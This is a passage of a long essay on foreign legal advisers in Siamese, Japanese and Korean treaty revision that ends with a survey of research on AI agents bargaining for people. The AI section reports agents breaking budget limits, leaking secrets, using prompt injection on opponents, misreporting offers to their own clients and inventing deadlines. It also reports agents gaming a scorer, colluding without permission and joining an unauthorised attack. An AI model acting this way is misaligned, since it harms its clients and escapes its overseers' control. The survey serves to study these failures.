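In 1919 a Siamese delegate had failed to get an appointment with Lord Curzon, who was running the Foreign Office. He also discovered that the Siamese minister in London had not answered the letter announcing Curzon's new responsibilities. Sayre approached London differently and used social connections to reach the people who would decide. Oblas traces his progress through Sayre's letters and official records:

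- **23 and 24 February.** Sayre had two interviews with Austen Chamberlain, the foreign secretary, which friends had arranged. Chamberlain found him capable and businesslike, and concluded that there was a good deal to be said for his proposal.
- **By 28 February.** He saw Victor Wellesley, an under-secretary, who promised a quick decision. Phraya Prabha, now minister in London, introduced him to the two heads of the Far Eastern department, and he also spoke to an under-secretary at the Board of Trade.
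- **4 March.** Over lunch, the director of the Far Eastern department told him that Britain would probably agree to negotiate.
- **5 March.** Members of the Board of Trade approved the idea of a new commercial treaty.
- **6 March.** Sayre put Siam's case to the Foreign Office, the Board of Trade, the Colonial Office and the India Office together. Prabha then telegraphed Bangkok that Britain had consented to negotiate.

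Sayre wrote that the officials' "entire ignorance of the real Siamese situation" had struck him, and he believed there would have been no hope of a good treaty without these conversations. He may have been right, since the same ministry had flatly refused in 1919. But it had also said then that Britain would wait for other powers, and by March 1925 the United States, Japan and France had all signed. So Sayre had a much stronger case than the delegate whom Curzon had been too busy to see.

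The British signed on 14 July. They accepted Siam's control of its customs and changed the guarantees of 1909 without giving them all up. Oblas notes that Britain could ask Siam to keep its European legal advisers for a reasonable time after the codes were complete, even after evocation ended. The treaty text published by FCDO (1926) also extended an earlier agreement on people of Asian descent to those born in British protectorates and protected states. This would have included natives of Kedah and the other Malay states that Siam had ceded.

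Sayre later gave the dates of the whole series in *The Passing of Extraterritoriality in Siam* (1928):

| Treaty with | Signed | Ratifications exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 16 December 1920 | 1 September 1921 |
| Japan | 10 March 1924 | 22 December 1924 |
| France | 14 February 1925 | 12 January 1926 |
| Netherlands | 8 June 1925 | 24 August 1926 |
| Britain | 14 July 1925 | 30 March 1926 |
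| Spain | 3 August 1925 | 28 July 1926 |
| Portugal | 14 August 1925 | 31 July 1926 |
| Denmark | 1 September 1925 | 13 March 1926 |
| Sweden | 19 December 1925 | 25 October 1926 |
| Italy | 9 May 1926 | 18 March 1927 |
| Belgium | 13 July 1926 | 25 March 1927 |
| Norway | 16 July 1926 | 9 February 1927 |

The American customs clause depended on every other power's agreement, so Siam remained bound by the three per cent limit until Belgium ratified, more than six years after James's treaty.

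The next king, Prajadhipok, also consulted Sayre on how to govern Siam. In July 1926 Sayre sent him a draft constitution of twelve articles. It left supreme power with the King but gave the daily work of government to a premier whom the King could dismiss.

### Whether Siam used Americans as bait

Kenneth Young, in an article of 1969 on the American advisers, compared Siam's method to a line in *Measure for Measure* about catching a saint by baiting the hook with saints. As Oblas summarises the argument, the adviser's Western manners and techniques were the bait for Western governments. Oblas considers this misleading, and answers with several facts:

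- Westengard approached Hamilton King in 1909 on his own initiative, twice used his leave to lobby in Washington, and continued after he retired.
- Charoon at first wanted a Siamese official to negotiate with the Americans, and Devawongse resisted sending James.
- Siam reduced Pitkin's post against Washington's wishes, which it would hardly have done if it had wanted to exploit his nationality.
- Charoon and Buri designed the approach of 1919, and Charoon handled the French talks.
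- Vajiravudh sent Sayre to Europe only after Sayre had announced that he was leaving.

Oblas argues convincingly that the Siamese made the strategy themselves. James was only one of six people at the Paris meeting, and the Siamese overruled their advisers when they disagreed, as Devawongse did over the American offer of 1909. The advisers contributed more on customs, which Westengard and James kept raising while Devawongse concentrated on the courts. Senior Siamese officials took it up only in 1919.

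But Oblas dismisses the matter of nationality too quickly. When Phraya Suriya recruited an American in 1902, he hoped this would win sympathy in Washington, and Miller's letter to Westengard shows that it did. At the Paris meeting, Prabha wanted someone to put Siam's case to influential Americans as Westengard had done. Even if an adviser acted out of his own enthusiasm, the government could have hired him partly for his connections and then let him use them. Siam knew that Americans were useful in Washington and took advantage of this when an opportunity came, though it probably had no long-term plan of the kind Young describes.

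Sayre's American nationality also explains little of his success in Europe. The French and British had no special reason to please an American, and he persuaded them with personal contacts, good preparation and the treaties that other powers had already signed.

### Sayre in the State Department

Siam had accepted some unwelcome clauses to get its new treaties. Prince Damras, its minister in Washington, reminded the Americans of this in 1933 in *The Siamese Minister (Prince Damras) to the Secretary of State*, and asked for changes. Siam wanted the right to set up state monopolies, which only the American treaty restricted. It also wanted most-favoured-nation treatment for its exports in return for the treatment it gave American goods. Raymond Stevens, Adviser in Foreign Affairs since 1926, handled the talks.

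By 1935 Sayre was an assistant secretary of state. That December, according to the Siamese memorandum in the Office of the Historian's collection, his "good offices" led the State Department to accept a new article on monopolies that it had earlier asked to postpone. Sayre also helped choose Siam's next adviser that year, according to Numnonda. Stevens consulted him before recommending Frederick Dolbeare, a former American diplomat, and Sayre agreed.

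Sayre now had a conflict of interest. He owed his loyalty to the United States, but he had been Siam's lawyer and knew what its ministers had been prepared to concede in 1925. Siam had also given him a noble title, a permanent appointment as minister plenipotentiary and a place on the Permanent Court of Arbitration. Numnonda does not say whether he gave up the two posts. Both governments had some reason to worry, but neither seems to have objected, and the Siamese clearly saw him as a friend.

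On 5 November 1936 the Siamese minister, Phya Abhibal Rajamaitri, called at the State Department to give notice ending the treaty of 1920. Siam gave the same notice to all its treaty partners that day. *Memorandum by the Chief of the Division of Far Eastern Affairs (Hornbeck)* (1936) records that the minister then asked whether Sayre was available and went to see him at once. Rajamaitri's note, *The Siamese Minister (Rajamaitri) to the Secretary of State* (1936), asked the United States to give up its "theoretical and unused" right of evocation.

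Siam again wanted an American treaty first. In 1936 the American chargé in Bangkok reported that the Siamese expected better terms from Washington, which they could then cite to France, Britain and Japan (Chapman, *The Chargé in Siam (Chapman) to the Secretary of State*). Devawongse had pursued the same idea before the war.

The Americans held out on some points despite Sayre's presence. After Sayre's talks with the minister, Secretary of State Cordell Hull sent detailed counter-proposals, which the Office of the Historian published as *The Secretary of State to the Siamese Minister (Abhibal Rajamaitre)*. Hull allowed monopolies if they bought foreign goods fairly. He rejected a clause that would have made Americans' rights depend on local law, because Siam could then have removed those rights by passing a statute, and he refused to exempt import quotas from most-favoured-nation treatment.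 He would give up evocation, a right the United States had never used, only if the two governments agreed on the rest.

The United States and Siam signed their treaty on 13 November 1937. Ten days later, Britain settled its own right of evocation in an exchange of notes that took effect the same day (UK Parliament, *Exchange of Notes between His Majesty's Government in the United Kingdom*, 1937). Numnonda says the United States led the way, while Koompirochana says Britain was the first to abolish the last remnants of its jurisdiction. Both may be right, because the Americans signed first but their treaty still needed ratification.

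## What the advisers had in common and how much they achieved

By the end of 1937, Siam and Japan had both regained the powers they had hired foreign lawyers to help them recover. Korea also had Western advisers, but Japan annexed it in 1910. Siam and Japan kept their independence and may have succeeded for other reasons, so an estimate of what such advisers could do has to include Korea.

| Adviser | In post | Chosen by | Who could check the work | Sharpest conflict of interest | Result |
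|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boissonade (French) | Japan, 1873–1895 | Japanese government | Japanese code commissioners and two councils | The 1887 treaty would have sent his own civil code abroad for inspection | Helped defeat that treaty; his penal code took effect but his civil code did not |
| Denison (American) | Japan, 1880–1914 | Foreign Ministry, on an American diplomat's advice | Ministers, some trained in Western law | None serious on record | Helped write two peace treaties and probably the British treaty of 1894 |
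| Denny (American) | Korea, late 1880s | China | The King and a foreign office that opposed him | Owed his post to China | Argued that Korea was sovereign; China kept its claim until 1895 |
| Rolin-Jaequemyns (Belgian) | Siam, 1892–1901 | Siamese government | The King and Prince Devawongse | Judicial post in the Congo Free State | Siam lost the east bank of the Mekong |
| Strobel (American) | Siam, 1903–1908 | Siamese government | The King, sometimes months late | Offered Britain land before he told the King | Treaties of 1904 and 1907, and the plan for 1909 |
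| Westengard (American) | Siam, 1903–1914 | Siamese government, as Strobel's assistant | Two kings and Devawongse | Britain insisted on negotiating through him | Treaty of 1909 and the first approach to Washington |
| Stevens (American) | Korea, 1904–1908 | Japan | Nobody on the Korean side | Over twenty years in Japanese service | Korea lost control of its diplomacy in 1905 |
| Padoux (French) | Siam, 1905–1914 | Siam, but he had to be French | A committee of ministers | Promoted French legal training | Penal code of 1908 |
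| Baty (British) | Japan, from 1916 | Foreign Ministry | Ministry officials and Japanese jurists | Japan and Britain went to war in 1941 | The League rejected the case for Manchukuo |
| James (American) | Siam, about 1918–1923 | Siamese government | Devawongse, Prince Charoon and other diplomats | Negotiated with his own government | American treaty of 1920 |
| Sayre (American) | Siam, 1923–1925 | Siamese government | Prince Traidos and the ministers in Europe | Later dealt with Siam as an American official | French and British treaties of 1925 |

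Most of these advisers had outside ties. Siam chose Strobel partly because America did not want its land, but even he had a French decoration. According to Oblas, France gave it to him for helping to settle a claim against Chile. Within months of joining Siam's service, he was urging the King to accept French terms. Nothing suggests that the decoration influenced him, but a careful client would have asked about it.

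### Judging their loyalty

The Siamese wrote warmly about their American advisers. Prince Devawongse told Westengard's widow that Siam had lost "a true friend indeed". When James's wife asked to buy the teak table in their government lodgings, Devawongse gave it to her. These gestures show that he liked both families, but not how well the two men had negotiated.

Complaints from the other side are better evidence because they are hard to fake. Boissonade angered the French minister in Tokyo, and Westengard angered the American minister in Bangkok. Strobel looks worse by this test, since the British envoy admired him while princes at the Siamese court thought he had given away too much. The test is imperfect, because a good negotiator may please both sides.

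### What kept advisers loyal

An adviser's loyalty depended less on who picked him than on who had paid him before and might pay him again. Foreign powers picked both Denny and Stevens to advise Korea. Denny, a former American consul-general in Shanghai, owed China only for one recommendation, and he came to oppose Chinese policy. Stevens owed most of his career to Japan and remained loyal to it.

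A government that chose its adviser could look into his past, as Siam did with Strobel. But even Siam was not completely free to choose its foreign staff. Singh points out that under the 1904 treaty, it needed an understanding with France before putting foreign officers in command of certain troops.

Coming from a country without territorial ambitions was most useful when an adviser dealt with frontiers. Padoux was French, and he wrote Siam a good penal code while France was taking Siamese land, but his work did not involve frontiers and a committee of ministers reviewed his drafts. Strobel was American and still undervalued the Malay states.

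The evidence that reputation kept advisers loyal is weak. A famous jurist would have been ashamed to be caught betraying a client, but he would also have wanted Western colleagues to think him reasonable, which could make him too ready to compromise. Denison was not well known when Japan hired him, yet ministers kept him for 34 years.

Able ministers made the most difference to how much the advisers achieved. Komura could check Denison's English, and King Chulalongkorn improved on Strobel's terms in 1909. The worst lapse in Siam came when Strobel kept his offer to Britain from the people who could have corrected it.

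Governments also needed to be able to dismiss an adviser or reduce his post. Siam reduced Pitkin's post, while Korea had no right to do either to Stevens. But it mattered who held this power. Boissonade stayed in Japan for eight years after he opposed Foreign Minister Inoue Kaoru's treaty. If Inoue could have dismissed him at will, Boissonade might have kept his objections to himself.

These conditions usually occurred together, because able ministers also tended to choose advisers well and supervise them closely. Eleven careers are too few to show how much each condition contributed.

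### The office that trained Siam's diplomats

Siam trained some of its able ministers in the adviser's office. According to Oblas, the office ran a programme in law and diplomacy that produced the elite of the diplomatic corps. The adviser worked much as a lawyer does for a client, drafting proposals, reviewing the other side's clauses and arguing Siam's case, so his assistants could learn by watching real negotiations.

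By the Paris meeting of September 1919, its former trainees, including Charoon and Traidos, were setting Siam's strategy. James had already told an American diplomat that his own post was unnecessary unless Siam consulted him on important questions. In 1925 Sayre reported to Traidos from Europe.

Charoon had also studied law in England, so the office deserves only part of the credit. Even with his training, he still needed an adviser, and James had to correct him on the British treaty. But Charoon could understand the correction and still reject the adviser's strategy.

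According to Singh's summary, the legal historian Arnulf Becker Lorca argues that lawyers from countries like Siam took up international law and used it to claim equality with Europe. Genin (2018), in *Eurocentrisme et modernité du droit international, 1860-1920*, describes these lawyers as men who trained in Europe and went home to demand equal treatment. Genin doubts that Siam fits this pattern in the 1890s, when the leading figure was the Belgian Rolin-Jaequemyns. Charoon fits it much better, as does Adachi Mineichirō, who headed the Japanese government's legal affairs from 1903 to 1907 and later became president of the Permanent Court of International Justice. Both countries most needed foreign advisers in the years before they had such people of their own.

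### Owen Denny in Korea

Korea paid tribute to China, and in the 1880s the Chinese viceroy Li Hongzhang wanted to tighten China's hold on it. He arranged the recall of the previous foreign adviser, a German, and persuaded Denny to advise King Kojong. China expected Denny to take its side, according to *In the Service of His Korean Majesty*.

The King also wanted to employ George Foulk, an American naval officer who had run the United States legation in Seoul. Grishina (2022), in *The King's Gambit*, follows the Chinese campaign to remove him:

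1. In late 1886 a Shanghai newspaper printed parts of Foulk's secret report on a failed coup in Seoul.
2. The Korean foreign minister, Kim Yun-sik, accused Foulk of publishing falsehoods about Korea. He withdrew the charge in March 1887, then revived it and demanded that Foulk leave. Yuan Shikai, the Chinese resident in Seoul, supported him.
3. The American minister refused, because messages from the palace assured him that the King wanted Foulk to stay.
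4. China then told Washington that Foulk was helping to plan a rebellion. On 15 June 1887 the American navy cancelled his leave and ordered him to report to a ship.

Siam could hire an American adviser and keep him, but the King of Korea lost his because China could complain to the US government, which cared more about China than about Korea.

That summer Min Yŏng-ik, an ally of the King, warned foreign diplomats that China was planning a coup, and he gave Denny the most detailed version. No coup took place, and Grishina infers from circumstantial evidence that the King arranged the rumour to keep China quiet while he sent envoys abroad. If so, Denny's client deceived him. The King may not have trusted an adviser whom China had recommended, or he may have thought that Denny would sound more convincing if he believed the story.

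In 1888 Denny argued in *China and Korea* that Korea was not a dependency of China. A cataloguer for the University of Oregon's digital library, which holds the pamphlet, calls the argument unconvincing. The question was difficult because European lawyers distinguished sovereign states from dependent ones, while people in East Asia could describe Korea as a vassal of China that still ran its own government and diplomacy. Korea's treaties with Western states were therefore compatible with either view, and historians still disagree about which was correct.

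China conceded the point only after Japan defeated it in war. It recognised "the full and complete independence and autonomy of Korea" in the peace treaty of 1895, quoted in *China's Intercourse with Korea*. China and Korea signed their first equal treaty in 1899, and Lee (2008) credits it with giving Korea at least a semblance of sovereign independence. China had now accepted the whole of Denny's argument, but Japan annexed Korea in 1910.

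Korea even had a written promise of American help. In their 1882 treaty, printed in *Directory and Chronicle 1888*, the United States and Korea each promised to "exert their good offices", or mediate, if a third power treated the other unjustly. American diplomats warned Japan about its conduct in Korea in 1894. But the United States signed its new treaty with Japan that November, and ten years later its minister in Tokyo did not object when Japan chose Korea's advisers.

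Some historians have blamed the Korean ruler, Kojong. Tyler Dennett, an American, denied that President Roosevelt had betrayed the country. *Emperor Gwangmu's Diplomatic Struggles to Protect His Sovereignty before and after 1905* defends Kojong, who took the title of emperor in 1897, and argues that he tried diplomacy consistently and systematically. Van Lieu, in *Of Parts and Wholes*, reviews Sangpil Jin's study of the repeated proposals to make Korea neutral, which covers 1882 to 1907 and uses records from eleven countries. None of the proposals led to a lasting guarantee like the one Britain and France gave central Siam in 1896.

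Korea is an imperfect test of Denny's work. He argued against China, but it was Japan that took Korea, long after he wrote. The King's government was also divided, and its foreign minister worked with the Chinese resident. Still, Denny argued Korea's case against China, which had recommended him, and Korea later obtained the legal status he wanted, but neither kept the country independent.

### Legal reform and the example of China

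Advisers who wrote legal codes may have achieved more than those who negotiated. Kayaoglu's *Legal Imperialism* compares Japan, the Ottoman Empire and China, and connects the end of foreign courts there with the growth of state legal institutions. *Schattenboxen*, Berchtold's (2011) review of the book, adds that the abolition of these courts went together with the countries' recognition as equal members of the international legal community. If Kayaoglu is right, Boissonade's penal code may have done more for Japan than any diplomatic note Denison drafted.

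Japan's history supports this, and so does the clause in Siam's treaty with Britain that ended evocation as each code appeared. But Britain and the United States agreed to put their subjects under Siamese courts, with safeguards, many years before Siam finished its codes.

Good legal codes made it harder for foreign governments to defend keeping their courts in a country, but did not force them to give those courts up. China waited longer than Siam or Japan, although it also had codes and hired the same kind of advisers, including Padoux and Escarra. Britain and the United States kept their consular jurisdiction there until 1943, when they needed China as an ally against Japan. Turkey had inherited codes on French models from the Ottoman Empire, but the powers formally gave up their courts there only in 1923, after Turkey had won a war.

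### What a lawyer could and could not supply

A good draftsman could prevent losses that nobody else would notice for years. Westengard did this when he had the British clause on land near India amended. Japan, by contrast, lost the House Tax case because of the loose phrase "status quo". Genin reports that the Belgian jurist Édouard Descamps pleaded for Japan in that case and that Adachi praised his "admirable clarity", but the tribunal had to interpret wording that Japan had already signed.

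Advisers could also get people to listen to their client's case. Westengard won over the American missionaries' board, and Sayre's friends introduced him to the British foreign secretary. Being heard helped when the officials making the decision knew little about the client, but it could not replace a change in policy. Sayre could also point to other powers' signatures.

Advisers found it harder to transfer their credibility to their clients. Boissonade could make Japanese readers take an objection seriously, but hiring a famous adviser did not automatically earn a client respect in Europe. In 1875 Rolin-Jaequemyns's own Institute of International Law asked its members whether European law was compatible with the countries of the East, and Genin says they answered no.

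Some of the ideas that advisers might get credit for came from elsewhere. In December 1905 Strobel planned to ask only for higher customs duties. Oblas finds that full control of the tariff became Siam's aim only after the State Department offered it to Westengard. Westengard's contribution was to see how valuable the offer was.

No adviser could supply leverage. The client had to have something to give, withhold or threaten that the other side cared about. Siam had border provinces that France and Britain wanted, and Japan could offer trade in its interior. Strobel was good at spotting what France would give up for land, but he depended on Siam having land to offer. Siam and Japan also benefited from rivalry among the powers, which Korea could not use to protect itself.

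The treaties of the 1920s are the best evidence that advocacy worked, because Siam gave up no territory for them. The other governments also lost fairly little by signing them, since France had few citizens in Siam and the United States had never used its right of evocation. An able lawyer could persuade a government to give up something it hardly needed. But legal argument was unlikely to dissuade France, which wanted the east bank of the Mekong in 1893, or Japan, which wanted Korea in 1905.

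## AI agents that bargain for people: what tests have found

Historians can only estimate how much Siam's lawyer mattered in the talks of 1909, because nobody can repeat them with a different one. Researchers who study AI agents can repeat a negotiation hundreds of times, change only the agent, and compare the results. Most of their experiments are about buying and selling.

### How an AI advocate works

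An AI advocate is an AI agent that argues or bargains for a person or group on their instructions. The agents in these tests run on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A negotiation usually has three stages:

1. The client states a goal and some limits, such as the highest price to pay. These go into the prompt, the written instructions that guide the model.
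2. The agent exchanges messages and offers with the other side's agent.
3. One agent accepts the other's latest offer. The deal then binds both clients, although some systems ask the client to approve it first.

The agent sees the whole negotiation and the client often sees only the result, so clients have the same difficulty in checking the work as the ministers had with their lawyers. The law already gives human agents duties for this reason. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for personal AI agents, turns five of them into events that a computer can check:

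- **Loyalty.** The agent never accepts terms worse than the client's limit.
- **Obedience.** It takes binding steps only within the authority it has, and asks before going further.
- **Confidentiality.** It keeps the client's limit and weaknesses secret.
- **Candour.** It makes no false factual claims for the client.
- **Diligence.** It pursues other remedies if an institution stonewalls.

An agent can reach many deals and still fail at all five duties. The benchmark therefore also credits it for walking away when no acceptable deal exists.

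### A worked example

Suppose a buyer will pay up to 100 for a bicycle and the seller will take as little as 60. Any price in between leaves both better off. Together they gain 40, and the price determines how they split it.

| What happens | Price | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The buyer has a strong agent | 72 | 28 | 12 |
| The buyer has a weaker agent | 84 | 16 | 24 |
| The buyer's agent reveals the limit | 99 | 1 | 39 |
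| The buyer's agent ignores the limit | 105 | −5 | 45 |
| The agents fail to agree | none | 0 | 0 |

The weaker agent buys the bicycle for 84, when another agent would have got it for 72. The difference of 12 is 30 per cent of the total gain, but the deal still looks good to the buyer, who was willing to pay 100. To notice the loss, the buyer would have to know what the other agent would have paid, or that the seller would have taken 60.

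### Unequal agents

In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Zhu, Sun and colleagues had nine models buy and sell cars, electronics and property. They used real retail prices and wholesale costs estimated by the model GPT-4o. The buyers' budgets ranged from 20 per cent above the retail price to 20 per cent below the wholesale cost. The agents could bargain for up to 30 rounds.

OpenAI's o3 was the strongest bargainer overall, and GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, was the weakest. To measure what a weak agent costs its client, Zhu and colleagues compared pairings of models on the 39 negotiations that all of those pairings had completed. Their baseline was DeepSeek-R1, a strong Chinese model, bargaining against a copy of itself. When GPT-3.5 bought from DeepSeek-R1, it paid about 2 per cent more than the baseline. The average discount off the retail price fell from 6.1 to 3.0 per cent, so the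 weaker agent saved the buyer only about half as much.

When GPT-3.5 sold to DeepSeek-R1, the price fell by 14 per cent, and the seller's profit would fall by a larger share because the goods cost the same as before. Zhu and colleagues worry most about consumers who use small models on their own devices against merchants with powerful ones, but their figures suggest that a merchant with a weak agent would lose more on each sale than a consumer with one.

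*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) finds a similar pattern in simulated supply contracts. More capable models captured more of the available gain and were better at avoiding contracts that left their own side worse off than no deal. General progress in AI will not necessarily remove this inequality. *PieArena* (2026), a benchmark based on business-school cases, points out that negotiation gets harder as the opponent gets stronger. A client with a better agent gains little if the other side also has a better one.

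### A market with real goods

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested agents that bargained for real people over real possessions. In December 2025 the company's model Claude interviewed 69 employees, for less than ten minutes each, about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee had $100 to spend. Their agents then traded on the office messaging system without consulting them. In the version of the market whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to exchange the goods.

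Anthropic ran three other versions for comparison. In two of the four versions, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. People with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. Opus sold one broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku got $38 for it from the same buyer.

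These price gaps may be somewhat overstated. Anthropic assigned the models at random, but the agents chose their own trading partners, and Opus may have found more eager ones. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that its better model is worth having, though Zhu and colleagues found the same pattern with other companies' models.

Anthropic showed the employees their results from all four versions before revealing which model had represented whom. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. The employees also rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning fair to both sides. Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's averaged 4.06.

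Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents did not seem to notice their disadvantage. The rankings are weak evidence for this, because they lean towards Opus and 28 people are too few to distinguish a modest preference from chance. Some employees may also have cared more about which items they got than about two or three dollars. The fairness ratings are better evidence, and they fit the bicycle example, where a buyer who pays less than the limit has little reason to complain.

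### How much the instructions matter

Some of the employees told their agents to bargain hard. These employees had also set higher asking prices, and after Anthropic adjusted for that, the instruction had no significant effect on what they earned.

Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, found that instructions could matter a lot. They recruited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write prompts for negotiating agents, which then held about 120,000 negotiations over a chair, a tenancy and a job. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, so the differences between them came from the prompts.

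Agents prompted to be warm, meaning friendly and sympathetic, reached more deals but got less from them. Dominant agents got more from the deals they reached. The agent with the best overall results was prompted to prepare first by working out its priorities, an acceptable price range, the point at which to walk away and the other side's likely aims. It reached agreement in 81 per cent of its negotiations and won a larger share of the gains than 93 per cent of its competitors.

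The two experiments are compatible, since a request to haggle hard may add little to what a capable model already does, while a detailed plan can help a weak model a lot. Anthropic's market was also much smaller. The company notes that its result is in some tension with research by Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that how people prompted their agents affected how well the agents performed.

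### Broken limits and leaked secrets

In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, a small Chinese model, exceeded the buyer's budget in about 12 per cent of cases, and GPT-3.5 did so in 6 per cent. The model o3 was a better bargainer than GPT-4o-mini but went over budget more often (2.7 against 0.4 per cent). Every model kept to the budget when it was at least as high as the retail price, so these failures would hurt poorer clients most.

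Buyers' agents had instructions not to reveal their budgets unless necessary, but many did so as soon as the seller asked. The seller then aimed for that figure, and some agents with generous budgets paid more than the listed price. Agents with large budgets also settled sooner. The average discount was almost nine percentage points smaller at the highest budget than at the lowest.

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) also finds language models too ready to settle. It compares them with people and with programs that calculate the best offer. The language models bargained cautiously and accepted most offers, while the programs often rejected them.

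A client could protect against this by giving the agent a lower limit than the real one, but the agent would then turn down some deals the client would have accepted. A better agent would know the real limit and still bargain as if it had less to spend.

Newer models still leak information. *Loyal Agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 disclosed a user's budget and lease constraints while negotiating a rental. An honest answer to a landlord's question helps the landlord but can cost the tenant money. *Loyal Agents* therefore proposes training agents against a simulated opponent, with a reward that depends on what the opponent infers.

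Keeping a client's secrets does not by itself make an agent loyal. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) points out that an agent can keep every secret and still give way on price, or write a document that concedes what it had withheld in conversation. Another agent might guard a client's secrets so strictly that it refuses to summarise her own notes about selling her car.

One AI agent in the competition that Vaccaro and colleagues ran used prompt injection to extract secrets from its opponents. Its messages contained text that the opposing models treated as commands, which led them to reveal their bargaining positions. This tactic has no close equivalent among human negotiators, since a diplomat could not normally make an opponent read out confidential instructions by slipping an order into a letter. The agent won a larger share of the gains than any other, but its opponents, also AI agents,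 rated the experience of negotiating with it among the worst in the competition, which kept it from winning overall.

### Choosing among many sellers

A shopper's agent also has to decide whom to deal with. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft, with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer's agent looked for a restaurant or contractor that met all the customer's requirements at the lowest price.

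When the simulation gave the agents the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. Longer lists usually led to worse results. With a hundred search results instead of three, the total benefit to customers fell by 65 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 and by 44 per cent for GPT-5, which Bansal and colleagues had set to do as little reasoning as possible.

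The agents also took the first offer they received between 60 and 100 per cent of the time, and almost never took the third. If real agents did the same, a business could gain more by answering quickly than by cutting its prices.

Some of the businesses cheated by claiming awards they had not won, inventing reviews, spreading scare stories about competitors or using prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to all of these tactics, but prompt injection often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send all their payments to the cheating business.

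Bansal and colleagues attribute the customers' losses to mistakes by the agents, because the agents had no goals that conflicted with the customers'. A real shopping agent might come from a company that earns commission from sellers, and customers could then lose money even if the agent made no mistakes.

### A preference for machine-written text

An AI advocate may gain an advantage from the way it writes. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), Laurito and colleagues asked five language models to choose between two texts about the same product, research paper or film, one written by a person and the other by a model. The models mostly preferred the machine-written text, and the researchers warn that AI systems might come to discriminate against people who write for themselves.

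One possible explanation was that each model favoured its own writing. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, checked this using the 21,828 valid choices in the original data. Models chose their own text only about two percentage points more often than expected, which could easily be chance. Their general preference for model-written text was far larger. For products, the five models chose GPT-4's descriptions 77 to 95 per cent of the time, while human judges chose them 36 per cent of the time.

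If this preference extends to real decisions, people who have any capable model write their petitions to an AI system, even a model from a different company, would have an advantage over people who write their own. But the experiment used models that are now old and had them choose between short descriptions. Żatuchin also found that in a typical run, the order of the two texts decided the choice for about 40 per cent of the items. The same percentages may not apply to legal arguments.

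### When the client stays involved

Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, tested whether clients do better if they supervise the negotiation. They ran 11,200 negotiations in seven games with eight models, including the recent GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. In some runs, the agent had only a written description of the client's preferences. In others, it could ask the client questions and needed the client's consent before closing a deal. Another language model played the client.

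Clients who took part earned 13.7 per cent more on average. The gain disappeared when they sent only stock replies such as "I'll leave it to you", and it was about half as large when they gave real answers only at the start. The gain came from the information they gave, so a client who only watches should not expect a better deal.

The benefit reached 36 per cent in a simple game about one price, but there was no significant gain in two games where the sides had to divide several kinds of goods. Only one side had an active client. If both sides had one, they could not both gain in a game about a single price, because one side gains what the other loses.

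Client involvement also brought a new problem, because agents misled or pressured their own clients in 14.3 per cent of games. One agent reported an offer of $52 when the other side had offered $48. Another said it would close the deal unless the client objected within two minutes, although the game had no time limit. Pan and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to find these cases, so the count may contain errors.

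Some of this is unavoidable, because an agent can only mislead a client it reports to. But agents with an active client also behaved badly towards the other side about twice as often, for example by making false statements or inventing rival buyers. The bad behaviour did not earn their clients more money. A client's approval is also a weaker safeguard than it appears, since the client may approve a deal because of a false report.

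### Agents that worked together without permission

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents, which it had meant to keep apart. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems.

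Many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and they worked together to trick the program that scored them. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently mainly to learn how the scoring program worked. They joined even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group.

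For the investigation, two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent only six days at OpenAI. They saw most of the messages and relied on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. The Redwood researcher, Greenblatt (2026), adds in a summary with the same title that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

The incident shows that agents can cooperate on something their operator has not authorised, even when the operator has tried to separate them. But these agents were not bargaining for anyone, and those with impossible tasks had a common goal, whereas a buyer's agent and a seller's agent are supposed to have opposing goals. Bargaining agents might still come to share a goal if their developers rewarded both of them for closing deals, which could hurt a client who would be better off without a deal. This is conjecture, as the investigators did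 not study bargaining.

### What bargaining tests cannot show about politics

A laboratory game usually gives each client a number, such as the most a buyer will pay, and the researcher can measure the result against it. Political clients rarely have such a number. Nobody in Bangkok could have said exactly how much land it was worth giving up to bring British subjects under Siamese courts. Without an agreed measure, a researcher cannot calculate that an agent lost 30 per cent of the gain, and the client cannot give the agent a clear limit.

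The tests also start with two sides that are willing to talk, and usually with a deal that would benefit both. In politics the stronger side can refuse to negotiate, as Britain did when Siam asked it to reopen their treaty in 1919. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* is closer to this situation, because some of its institutions stonewall and it records whether the agent takes the matter further. But taking a matter further helps only if there is somewhere to take it, which Siam lacked in 1893 when it proposed arbitration and France sent gunboats.

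Most of the games end after one deal. The agents in the competition met for single negotiations, and those in Microsoft's market could not learn from earlier purchases. Governments deal with one another for decades, and what one concedes to a neighbour may affect its talks with everyone else, as happened to Japan under the most-favoured-nation clause. An agent that tricks its opponent may score very well in a game, but the same trick could ruin a government's next negotiation.

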